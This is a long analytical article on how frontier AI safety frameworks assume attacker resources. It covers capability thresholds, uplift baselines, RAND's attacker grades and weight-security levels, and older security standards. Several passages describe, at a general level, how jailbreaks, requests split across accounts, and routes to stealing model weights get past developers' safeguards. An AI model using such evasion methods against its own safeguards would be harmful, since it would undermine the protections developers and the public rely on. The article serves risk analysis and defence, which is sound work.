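# What resources frontier safety frameworks assume a threat actor will spend

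## What a capability threshold leaves unsaid about the attacker

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer lists the abilities that would make one of its models dangerous and says what it will do once a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such policies in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies followed after signing voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The policies cover only a few dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.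 Its reports come closest to a shared account of how these policies work, but they present the companies' own view.

Every framework relies on thresholds, which the developer sets in advance and which call for closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four kinds. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing power used to train the model. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites, for contrast, the US aviation standard that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An outcome-based threshold describes a disaster and the scenarios that lead to it. A capability threshold describes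 something the model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. Most developers use capability thresholds because training compute is a poor guide to danger and nobody can yet estimate the risk directly with much confidence.

The resulting rule is that if tests show the ability, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further. Ziosi and colleagues write that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the threat landscape, which includes who is attacking and what resources they have.

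A hypothetical threshold such as "the model can help someone carry out a destructive cyberattack" is neither true nor false until it specifies the attacker, their resources, how long they have, and what they could have done without the model. "Someone" could be a teenager with a free account and a weekend, or an intelligence service with forty engineers, a copy of the model and a year. The same model may be useless to the teenager and valuable to the service, or the reverse, since the service may already have better methods.

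In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the industry's cyber thresholds and found that they often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, so developers who test without experts may underestimate the risk. They quote a rare exception from the AI developer Magic, which in 2024 described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on compute and gets a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. These figures are specific enough to dispute, unlike the phrase "meaningful assistance".

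In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and the level of the attacker. It also concedes that frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

### What an attacker can bring

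A resource assumption is whatever a threshold or a test supposes the attacker has. It has at least nine parts.

| Resource | What more of it changes |
|---|---|
| Money | Buys most of the items below, including other people's skills |
| Inference compute (computing power spent running the model) | More attempts, longer reasoning, more copies working at once |
| Fine-tuning compute (computing power spent training the model further) | Strips out refusals or adds skill in a narrow field |
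| Calendar time | Room for failure, and for better tools to appear |
| Scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work through many steps) | Lets the model run commands, keep notes and recover from errors |
| Expertise | Better instructions, and an eye for wrong answers |
| Team size | Parallel work and a wider mix of skills |
| Access to the model | Decides which of the developer's safeguards stand in the way |
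| Physical materials | Laboratories, equipment and ingredients that no text can replace |

Some of these resources substitute for one another. An expert who can tell a promising lead from a dead end needs fewer attempts than a novice, and good scaffolding can replace some of the expert's patience. Access, however, limits what an attacker can do with the other resources. If the attacker uses a public interface, the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A fine-tuning service lets the customer retrain the model, but on the developer's machines. Someone who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run and alter it without the developer's knowledge, whether they stole the weights or downloaded an open release.

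Materials matter most in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a consensus threshold that concerns help for people with limited scientific training, but warns that information alone may not get them a wet laboratory or dangerous ingredients. A model could therefore pass every test of bioweapons knowledge and still leave most novices unable to make a weapon.

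Analysts who try to quantify risk have to specify the attacker. RAND, a US research organisation, defines five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, budget and expertise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assigns one of these grades to each of its scenarios, which range from phishing by an OC1 attacker to ransomware against a small company by an OC3 attacker.

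### Where the assumption enters

Developers make assumptions about the attacker when they test what the model can do, when they test the safeguards against misuse, and when they decide how well to protect the weights.

Capability testers try to find the most a model can do, using better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. This process, called elicitation, has no natural end, since a tester can always try one more prompt or spend another thousand dollars. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) bases the stopping point on testers' judgment of what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Testers might remove the model's safety restrictions to imitate a sophisticated adversary, or stick to easily available tools and common jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) to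 imitate a weaker one. The budget for elicitation therefore reflects an assumption about the attacker's resources, even if nobody writes it down.

A capability threshold also rests on an assumption about attackers' future tools. Techniques improve after a model's release, often quickly, so an attacker with a year to work will have tools that did not exist on the day of the test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a safety margin or putting an expiry date on the result. Attackers can also combine two models, one good at ideas and one good at execution, whereas a developer has tested only its own. Comparing developers is even harder, because each elicits capabilities in its own way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the lack of a standard makes the results of cyber tests difficult to compare.

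The safeguards test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model as released, with refusals and filters in place. The relevant resources are persistence, skill at jailbreaking and the number of accounts. An attacker may break a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several accounts, which a red team (people hired to attack the system) with one account and an afternoon would not try. One developer's standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires robustness against "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources". The paper criticizes the standard for not identifying those actors, although the same framework identifies them when it discusses containing the model.

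Protecting the weights means considering another attacker, a thief who may be an employee, a criminal gang or a state. The possibility of theft also affects when an ability becomes a risk. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so developers can test for it late. But an ability that would be especially dangerous in sophisticated hands is a risk as soon as it appears in training, because somebody could steal the model before its release.

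It is reasonable to assume different attackers when testing a model's capabilities and when deciding how to secure its weights, since the person typing into a chat window is seldom the one breaking into a data centre. But in frameworks that attach security measures to capability thresholds, the capability test determines whether the stronger protection applies. Suppose the testers assume, without stating it, that the attacker is a novice with a small budget, and the model does little for that novice. The model stays below the threshold, so the threshold does not require the developer to guard the weights against a state, even if a state's engineers could have got a great deal out of the model.

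### What repeated attempts buy

A hypothetical case shows how much the attacker's budget alone can change the verdict. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task 2% of the time, and each attempt costs $50. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 2% |
| 10 | $500 | 18% |
| 35 | $1,750 | 51% |
| 100 | $5,000 | 87% |
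| 228 | $11,400 | 99% |

The model is the same in every row, but a developer that assumes an attacker has $500 could fairly call success unlikely, while one that assumes $5,000 would have to call it likely.

The tester's own budget causes a second difficulty, because a few failed attempts are weak evidence that an attacker who can pay for more would also fail. Ten attempts at this task produce no successes 82% of the time, so a tester who stops there will usually report that the model cannot do it. Ruling out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence takes 149 failures in a row, which would cost $7,450.

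The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker doesn't learn from failures, and either assumption can be wrong. If the 2% is an average over many targets, the model may solve one target in fifty every time and the others never, in which case a hundred attempts at a single target still have only a 2% chance of success. Most real tasks probably fall between that extreme and full independence, which would make 87% too high for an attacker who simply reruns the model. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the table shows.

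The other assumption is that the attacker can recognise success. This is often easy in hacking, because the attacker can see whether the break-in worked. It is much harder for a novice with a hundred laboratory protocols, of which only one or two are sound, because finding those takes expertise or months of bench work. At $100 an output, checking also brings the total cost of the hundred attempts to $15,000.

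Failed attempts may also expose the attacker. If each one has a 5% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is at most about 29%, whatever the budget. Tests tend to leave out this risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that cyber ranges, the simulated networks in which developers test AI hackers, may have no defenders.

### Uplift and its baseline

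A high chance of success doesn't show that the model helped much if the attacker would have succeeded without it. Uplift is the chance of success with the model minus the baseline, which is the chance with some stated set of other tools. If the attacker above had a 60% chance without the model, $5,000 worth of attempts with it adds 27 percentage points, but if the attacker had almost no chance, it adds nearly 87.

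Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial that compares people working with the model to people working without it. The result depends on whom they recruit, because an expert may gain nothing from advice that greatly helps a novice. Researchers must also decide how large a gain counts. Frameworks use the terms "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that, in biology, developers must use their own judgement to interpret these words. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks.

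The choice of baseline is still unsettled. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists several candidates, including human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year and the company's own previous model. The Frontier Model Forum narrows the choice to two approaches. A developer can either keep the baseline fixed at a date, such as 2023, or measure marginal risk, which is the risk the new model adds to what is already available.

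The fixed date gives a clear standard, but the Forum argues that it could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum also argues that threats change over the years for reasons unrelated to AI. The moving baseline has a worse flaw, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose attackers start with a 10% chance of success and a developer's threshold is an uplift of five percentage points. Five models are released, each adding four points to the best one before it. None crosses the threshold, but the attackers' chance of success rises to 30%. Measured against the original baseline, the second model would have crossed the threshold.

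GovAI reports that some frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently say whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already released, so readers often can't tell which baseline applies. As a possible remedy, the Forum suggests that companies commit to standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. That might stop one company from falling behind the rest, but I see little in it to stop them all from gradually lowering their standards together.

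A baseline also needs a resource assumption. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to consider how much time the comparison group has, what they may look up, how expert they are and what reward they get for succeeding. If the group has only a search engine and one afternoon, almost any model will look powerful. For the $5,000 attacker, a fair test compares the model with whatever else $5,000 would have bought, such as a freelance hacker's time or more attempts with an older model.

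## RAND's five levels of attacker and the budgets behind them

Several developers now use the same scale to describe an attacker's resources. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) devised it at RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, specifically to work out how a company can stop thieves from copying a frontier model's weights. Companies and policymakers had no common way to discuss this, because two security teams could call a system "secure" while picturing very different intruders. The scale has five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), each with a matching level of protection, SL1 to SL5.

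### The five grades

Each level describes the most that an attacker at that level could put into a single operation against one target.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Expertise | Starting position | Example actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Limited professional skill in information security | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Many hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
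| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable in information security | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | Many lone professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10, or insiders | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for insiders | Experienced security professionals; insiders have much less skill | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders already have sensitive access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
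| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and more | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same professions, years ahead of public knowledge | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

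The figures are upper limits, so OC3 covers everything from just above a lone professional up to ten experts with $1 million. Three people with $50,000 would belong there. Nevo and colleagues treat the levels as points on a continuum. If a level's title and definition conflict, the definition applies, so a criminal gang with a state's resources would count as OC4.

The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold again to OC5. The OC3 and OC4 budgets both come to $100,000 per person, but the OC3 team spends that in months and the OC4 team in a year. The definitions don't specify whether the budget includes wages. A year of an experienced specialist's time could easily cost more than $100,000, so the OC4 figure makes most sense if it excludes the staff and tools a state already has.

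The chapter that defines the levels doesn't cite the costs of real operations to support these round numbers, but public figures elsewhere in the report allow a rough check. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which would cost about $1 billion if each operation used its full budget. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber forces, which is less than the maximum budget for one OC5 operation, although that operation would last for years. The budgets appear to be of the right order of magnitude, and the report intends them to be no more precise than that.

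OC3 covers both a disgruntled researcher and a gang of ten professional hackers. The researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but is already inside the company. Nevo and colleagues group the two because a company has to invest about as much to defend robustly against either, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap. The grade here therefore reflects the defender's costs rather than the attacker's resources. A reader who sees "OC3" in a safety framework still needs to find out which of the two attackers the developer had in mind.

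### How experts scored 38 attack routes

To find out what each grade could do, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing login credentials
- breaking the access-control system
- going around that system
- attacks specific to AI systems
- hard-to-obtain access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
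- physical intrusion
- supply-chain attacks, which go through the target's suppliers
- human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people

RAND listed an attack route if it found evidence that someone had used it in the real world. It also included routes that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few for which several experts vouched that real cases existed but were not public.

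The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each level of attacker. They gave initial scores, commented on drafts and debated the results in workshops. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

These percentages apply to a single operation against a single target, which the experts were to imagine as an average technology company with only commonplace security. An operation succeeds if it makes direct progress towards the weights, even if several obstacles remain. The percentages also account for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. Where attackers at the same level differ, the percentage is for the one best at that route.

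A count of the published scores shows how quickly the options multiply.

| Grade | Routes with more than a 20% chance | More than 60% | More than 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 of 38 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 | 2 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 | 9 |
| OC5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |

The largest gap is between OC2 and OC3, where the number of routes with better than a one-in-five chance of success almost doubles. The hundredfold increase in budget must explain part of this, but the scoring rule also contributes. Each OC3 score is the higher of the insider's and the syndicate's, so the OC3 row describes a composite attacker stronger than either.

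Human intelligence is the category that depends most clearly on resources. All five of its routes have the lowest score for OC1 and OC2 and the highest for OC5.

### What it means for a security level to hold

The scores determine the security level at which each defensive measure first appears, which is the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the route the measure defends against. For example, if OC3 scores above 1 on a route but OC2 does not, the defence against that route first appears in SL3. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND then revised the lists with its experts, partly so that if one safeguard failed, another would still be in place.

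| Level | What the system should achieve | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, regular updates, a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts that are untargeted or of moderate effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outside hackers |
| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that make copying the weights difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
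| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A system meets SL4 if it would likely stop most OC4 operations. The wording is weaker at SL5, where it is enough that someone could plausibly make such a claim. RAND attaches no number to "likely", "most" or "plausibly". The percentages in the feasibility scores can't supply those numbers, because they describe one step of a theft from a company with ordinary security, whereas a security level concerns the whole theft from a company that has installed the measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly criticizes RAND for defining the attacker in numbers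 but describing the chance of stopping that attacker in words.

The missing number could matter a lot. Suppose a company stops 90% of OC4 operations, which most people would accept as "likely" and "most". If it faces one such operation a year, it has a 10% chance of losing its weights that year. If it faces ten, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance is 65%. A second company that stops 99% would have about a 10% chance of losing its weights against the same ten, yet both could fairly claim SL4.

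SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that claims to meet SL2 is therefore not claiming to be protected against its own employees.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to reach SL5, which means protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing technology might take about five years. That assessment is already partly out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can now use proven technology to build dedicated SL5 facilities for running trained models. Limited connectivity, fixed software and tight physical access make these facilities unsuitable for an ordinary public chatbot, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A separate proposal, *SL5 Standard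 for AI Security*, sets out requirements for AI data centres and keeps RAND's description of the top attacker.

### The same grades applied to know-how

In July 2026 RAND extended the scheme from model weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the 2024 definitions of all five levels, with the same budgets, headcounts and time spans.

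They also keep the nine categories of attack, but list 44 routes instead of 38. Six are new, and most of those involve watching people or getting them to talk. They count the other 38 as inherited, although the two lists don't match exactly. The category for running unauthorised code, for example, has four routes in the older report and three in the newer one. Twenty experts rated the routes, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. The result is a parallel set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which a company adds to its protection for the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the framework conditional. It describes what a company would probably need to protect a given insight from a given grade of attacker, and leaves the company to decide whether the insight is worth protecting.

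Both studies used the same five grades of attacker, but their experts rated the attackers' abilities very differently. In 2024 the experts gave amateurs and lone professionals the lowest possible score on every human-intelligence route to the weights. In the newer study, participants rated human-intelligence threats to insights as highly feasible for all five grades, including OC1. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, but someone can give away a valuable idea in a casual conversation. An attacker with $1,000 and a few days may therefore have little hope of stealing the weights but a good chance of stealing an insight, so the grade alone doesn't determine how much danger an attacker poses.

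The OC budgets also don't include what the thief spends after the theft. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, though a poorer thief could sell it to a richer one. Using stolen weights takes far fewer resources. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $1,000 buys at least 200 million tokens, provided the thief can rent machines large enough to hold the model.

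### How much rests on expert judgement

RAND based nearly all of the scheme on interviews with experts, numbering 32 according to the report's methods chapter and 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and six worked for government on national security. Most commented on fewer than half of the 38 attack routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores. RAND therefore describes the published figures as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not as true averages. It overruled an expert only when known cases contradicted the claim, for instance when someone called a route infeasible for attackers who had already used it.

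The report's hundreds of real-world examples are good evidence that an attack route can work, but they don't establish how often it works or how much it costs, which is what the scores and budgets express.

Even the totals are inconsistent. By the published scores, nine routes are out of reach for OC3 and below but open to OC4 or OC5. Nevo and colleagues give the number as eight in the body of the report and "about a dozen" in the summary, where they refer to non-state actors. The discrepancy changes little, but it is a reason not to read much into a one-point difference between two scores.

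The experts largely agreed on what OC1 to OC3 can do and on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels, so the scheme has the weakest evidence where a theft would probably do the most harm. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to the low tens of people, and others found such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

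Secrecy makes this hard to fix. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the attacks they know of by well-resourced states never become public, so a count of detected attacks would understate what states can do. RAND gives other reasons its scores may be too low. Some attack routes are probably still unknown to the security profession, and known ones get easier as tools spread. RAND also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government used state power against it would have a much harder time than the scores imply.

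Nevo and colleagues warn that the full cost of an attack is a poor guide to what a state would have to spend on one more target. A way into a popular web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that has already developed the tool can use it again for very little, so the defender can't rule out attackers who would spend less than $500,000. The same warning applies to the budgets at the top of Nevo and colleagues' own scale, where a spending limit of $10 million is less informative about the attacker than the "vast infrastructure" listed beside it.

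*Securing AI Model Weights* presents its lists of measures as a rough blueprint for company policies. The lists are not meant to be a complete standard or a compliance regime, and are expected to need correction over time. Some developers commit to SL2 or SL4 in their frameworks. This makes the blueprint a requirement, and each developer has to decide for itself what counts as meeting it.

### Fixed budgets when AI does the work

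The definitions measure attackers in people, weeks and dollars. This implicitly assumes that the three rise together, because someone who wants the work of ten experts has to find and pay ten experts. AI agents weaken that link. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, writers including some who helped create the original scheme expect AI models to increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources.

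OC3 allows for ten professionals working for several months, which is 40 person-months if "several" means four. An attacker with OC2's $10,000 could buy the same amount of labour from AI agents once the agents can do a month of professional work for $250. This attacker would have OC2's budget and headcount but OC3's labour, and so would match two different levels in the table.

RAND's grades can still apply when AI labour is cheap, because each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the stated team. A lone hacker whose agents perform like ten professionals therefore counts as OC3, however little the hacker spends. But developers can no longer use the dollar figures to work out which people fall into which grade. A framework that assumes amateurs will stay at OC1 because they have only $1,000 would be relying on the price of AI labour, which can change with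 each new model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, cite prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a software flaw unknown to the vendor, depending on the platform. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget, and the most expensive costs more than twice what an OC3 syndicate can spend. An attacker whose AI agents can find such flaws no longer has to buy them, and gains an ability that the 2024 experts associated with much richer groups.

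AI labour can write code and search for flaws at any hour, but it doesn't supply legal cover, a tap on a telecoms network or ten years of trusted employment at the target. The scale may therefore fail unevenly, with lone attackers catching up on digital routes but remaining far behind on physical ones. Defenders can buy AI labour too, so the scores could move in either direction. Nevo and colleagues wrote that their scores reflected feasibility at the time, and flagged seven routes, including all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very rapidly. Reprinting the grades unchanged in 2026 keeps the two reports comparable, but it also means the budgets still describe the labour market of 2024.

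### Why a scale for thieves may not fit misuse

RAND's 2024 study covers the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights and explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate access. Much of its scale therefore doesn't apply to a customer who asks a public chatbot for help with a crime. Having "no access to the organisation", for example, doesn't hinder someone with a paid account. If the developer has released the weights openly, even an amateur can download what an OC5 operation might otherwise have spent years trying to steal.

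The expertise is also wrong, because OC1 to OC3 measure skill in information security, which matters little to someone planning a biological attack. A trained virologist with $5,000 and no knowledge of hacking would rank at or near the bottom of RAND's scale. Yet that person might get far more dangerous help from a model than would ten professional hackers with $1 million, who couldn't tell a sound laboratory protocol from a useless one.

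Researchers have borrowed the grades for misuse anyway, because they are among the few that come with numbers. The grades transfer most easily to the scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, where the criminals are hackers and RAND's description of their skills still applies. Even so, the paper changes the definitions. It expands OC2 from one person to between one and three. In a scenario of ransomware against a small or medium-sized company, the OC3 gang has about ten members and $1 million, but seeks an average ransom of around $100,000. No gang would knowingly spend $1 million on one such victim, so the money has to cover many attacks. This makes the budget closer to the gang's total resources, whereas RAND's figure was a limit for one specific operation.

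Developers have fewer existing attacker scales to draw on for biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds no previous attempt to standardise how developers analyse adversaries across both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It cites one alternative for biology, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. That scheme separates individuals from groups and rates them on their ability to do AI research, train a model from scratch, customise an existing model and do biological research. The virologist would score low on the AI skills and high on biology, a combination that a single scale from OC1 to OC5 cannot record.

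## How older security standards grade an attacker's effort

Before AI developers wrote safety frameworks, the engineers who certify smartcards and protect power plants had to decide how strong an attacker their systems should withstand. The most detailed method comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme with common rules for laboratories that test product security. Its testers score an attacker's skill, time and equipment separately, so they could describe someone like the virologist who can't hack, who ranks near the bottom of RAND's single scale from OC1 to OC5.

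### A score for each attack

*CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria evaluation manual, uses a score called "attack potential" to measure the effort a particular attack takes, from searching for a weakness to using it against the product. Testers rate five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the limit rises month by month from two to six; 19 for anything longer |
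| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 3; sensitive (limited to certain teams) 7; critical (limited to a few individuals) 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy (under a day of access and fewer than 10 samples) 1; moderate (under a month and fewer than 100 samples) 4; difficult (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) 10; none: the attack can't happen |
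| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Team size has little effect on the score. Several proficient people still score 3, and extra experts add points only if the attack needs strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware tampering. Money isn't a factor, although very expensive equipment can count as bespoke. RAND, by contrast, separates OC3 from OC4 partly by team size, which rises from ten people to a hundred.

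The total determines the attack's band. Before testing, the maker picks one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, shortened here to VAN.1 to VAN.5. The product fails if even one attack succeeds with too little effort.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
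| 20–24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

In a hypothetical attack, an attacker takes an encrypted portable drive from a hotel room for an evening and recovers its key by power analysis, a way of inferring a secret from small changes in a chip's electricity use.

1. She needs seven weeks to find the weakness and rehearse the attack, which scores 7.
2. The work takes an expert, which scores 6.
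3. She uses only public documents about the drive, which score 0.
4. She has the target for one evening and practises on four identical drives, so access is "easy" and scores 1.
5. Power-analysis tools are specialised equipment and score 4.

The total is 18, so the attack requires Moderate potential and the drive still meets VAN.3. If a better method cut the seven weeks to five days, the time score would drop from 7 to 1 and the total to 12, which is Enhanced-Basic. The drive would then fail VAN.3, even though the drive itself had not changed.

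A product that passes at VAN.3 resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, but it may still have flaws that someone with Moderate potential could exploit. Even a product that passes at VAN.5 may have flaws that take more than High potential to exploit.

### How firm the points are

Common Criteria warns that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a given technology. The weights produce some odd results. For example, an attack that takes a layman seven months with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment scores 19, one point more than the expert's seven-week attack on the drive.

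The manual's worked example is also inconsistent. A layman at an unguarded terminal guesses another user's pass number, which may be as short as four digits. The rules allow 5,026 four-digit numbers, and a lock-out limits the attacker to an average of one guess a minute, so success takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The manual scores this attack at 1 and calls it too easy to rate as Basic, although its table rates every score from 0 to 9 as Basic. The manual also describes the access as "easy", which would add a second point if the word has its technical meaning.

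Smartcard testers have adapted the method. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores an attack once for identifying it and once for exploiting it, then adds the results. The two scores can differ greatly, because an attack that took experts months to discover may be easy to repeat once someone publishes a script. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry standards body, compares the smartcard version with the original. On smartcards, more than four months of work adds 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation, but inside knowledge of the product adds up to 9 points for identification and 5 for exploitation.

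Adding the phases together describes the first attacker's effort well, but a later attacker who downloads the script needs only the effort of exploitation. This difference matters most when one discovery can be used against many targets. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and notes that existing methods don't really cover attacks made up of several parts. For connected devices, it considers remote attacks much more important than physical ones.

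The method is still in use. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers much the same factors but treats the number of samples separately from the window of opportunity.

### Levels in words for industrial plants

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, grades attackers without assigning points. IEC (2013) is the part that covers system requirements and security levels. The wording below comes mostly from PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, and the example attackers come from the LMU lecture notes *IEC 62443 SL Mapping* (2026).

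| Level | What the system should withstand | Example attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | None; the concern is unintentional error |
| SL 2 | Intentional violation with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation | Novices using other people's tools, disgruntled employees |
| SL 3 | Intentional violation with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control and moderate motivation | Hacktivists, organised crime |
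| SL 4 | Intentional violation with sophisticated means and high resources | States and advanced hacking groups |

There is also an SL 0, for systems that need no particular protection. These levels are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, despite the shared abbreviation.

The definitions are short enough for a plant manager to use, but they don't quantify "low" or "moderate" resources. Customer guidance for PLCnext, a platform for industrial controllers, gives practical examples of the levels but describes SL 2 resources as "limited/common", which is no easier to measure. Two competent assessors could therefore place the same gang at different levels and have no agreed way to resolve the difference.

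The levels also assume that skill, resources and motivation rise together. A disgruntled control engineer has few resources, but may know the plant well and be highly motivated to damage it. LMU lists disgruntled employees under SL 2, but the engineer's skills fit the wording of SL 3. RAND ranked such insiders equal to criminal syndicates.

Common Criteria counts motivation as part of attack potential but gives it no points, noting that the probability of an attack is hard to derive from motivation except at the extremes. Motivation can still matter indirectly, since a determined attacker is likely to acquire more skill and equipment.

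A practical advantage of IEC 62443 is that engineers assign a security level to each zone (a group of equipment) and each conduit (a connection between zones), and then choose components to match. Within one plant, they can assume a state attacker for the safety controls and a careless visitor for the car-park display.

### The Defense Science Board's price of entry

In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. The report sorts attackers into six tiers, mainly by whether they use known weaknesses, find new ones or create them.

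| Tier | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Use malicious code and plans that others developed | A phishing email from an unknown sender |
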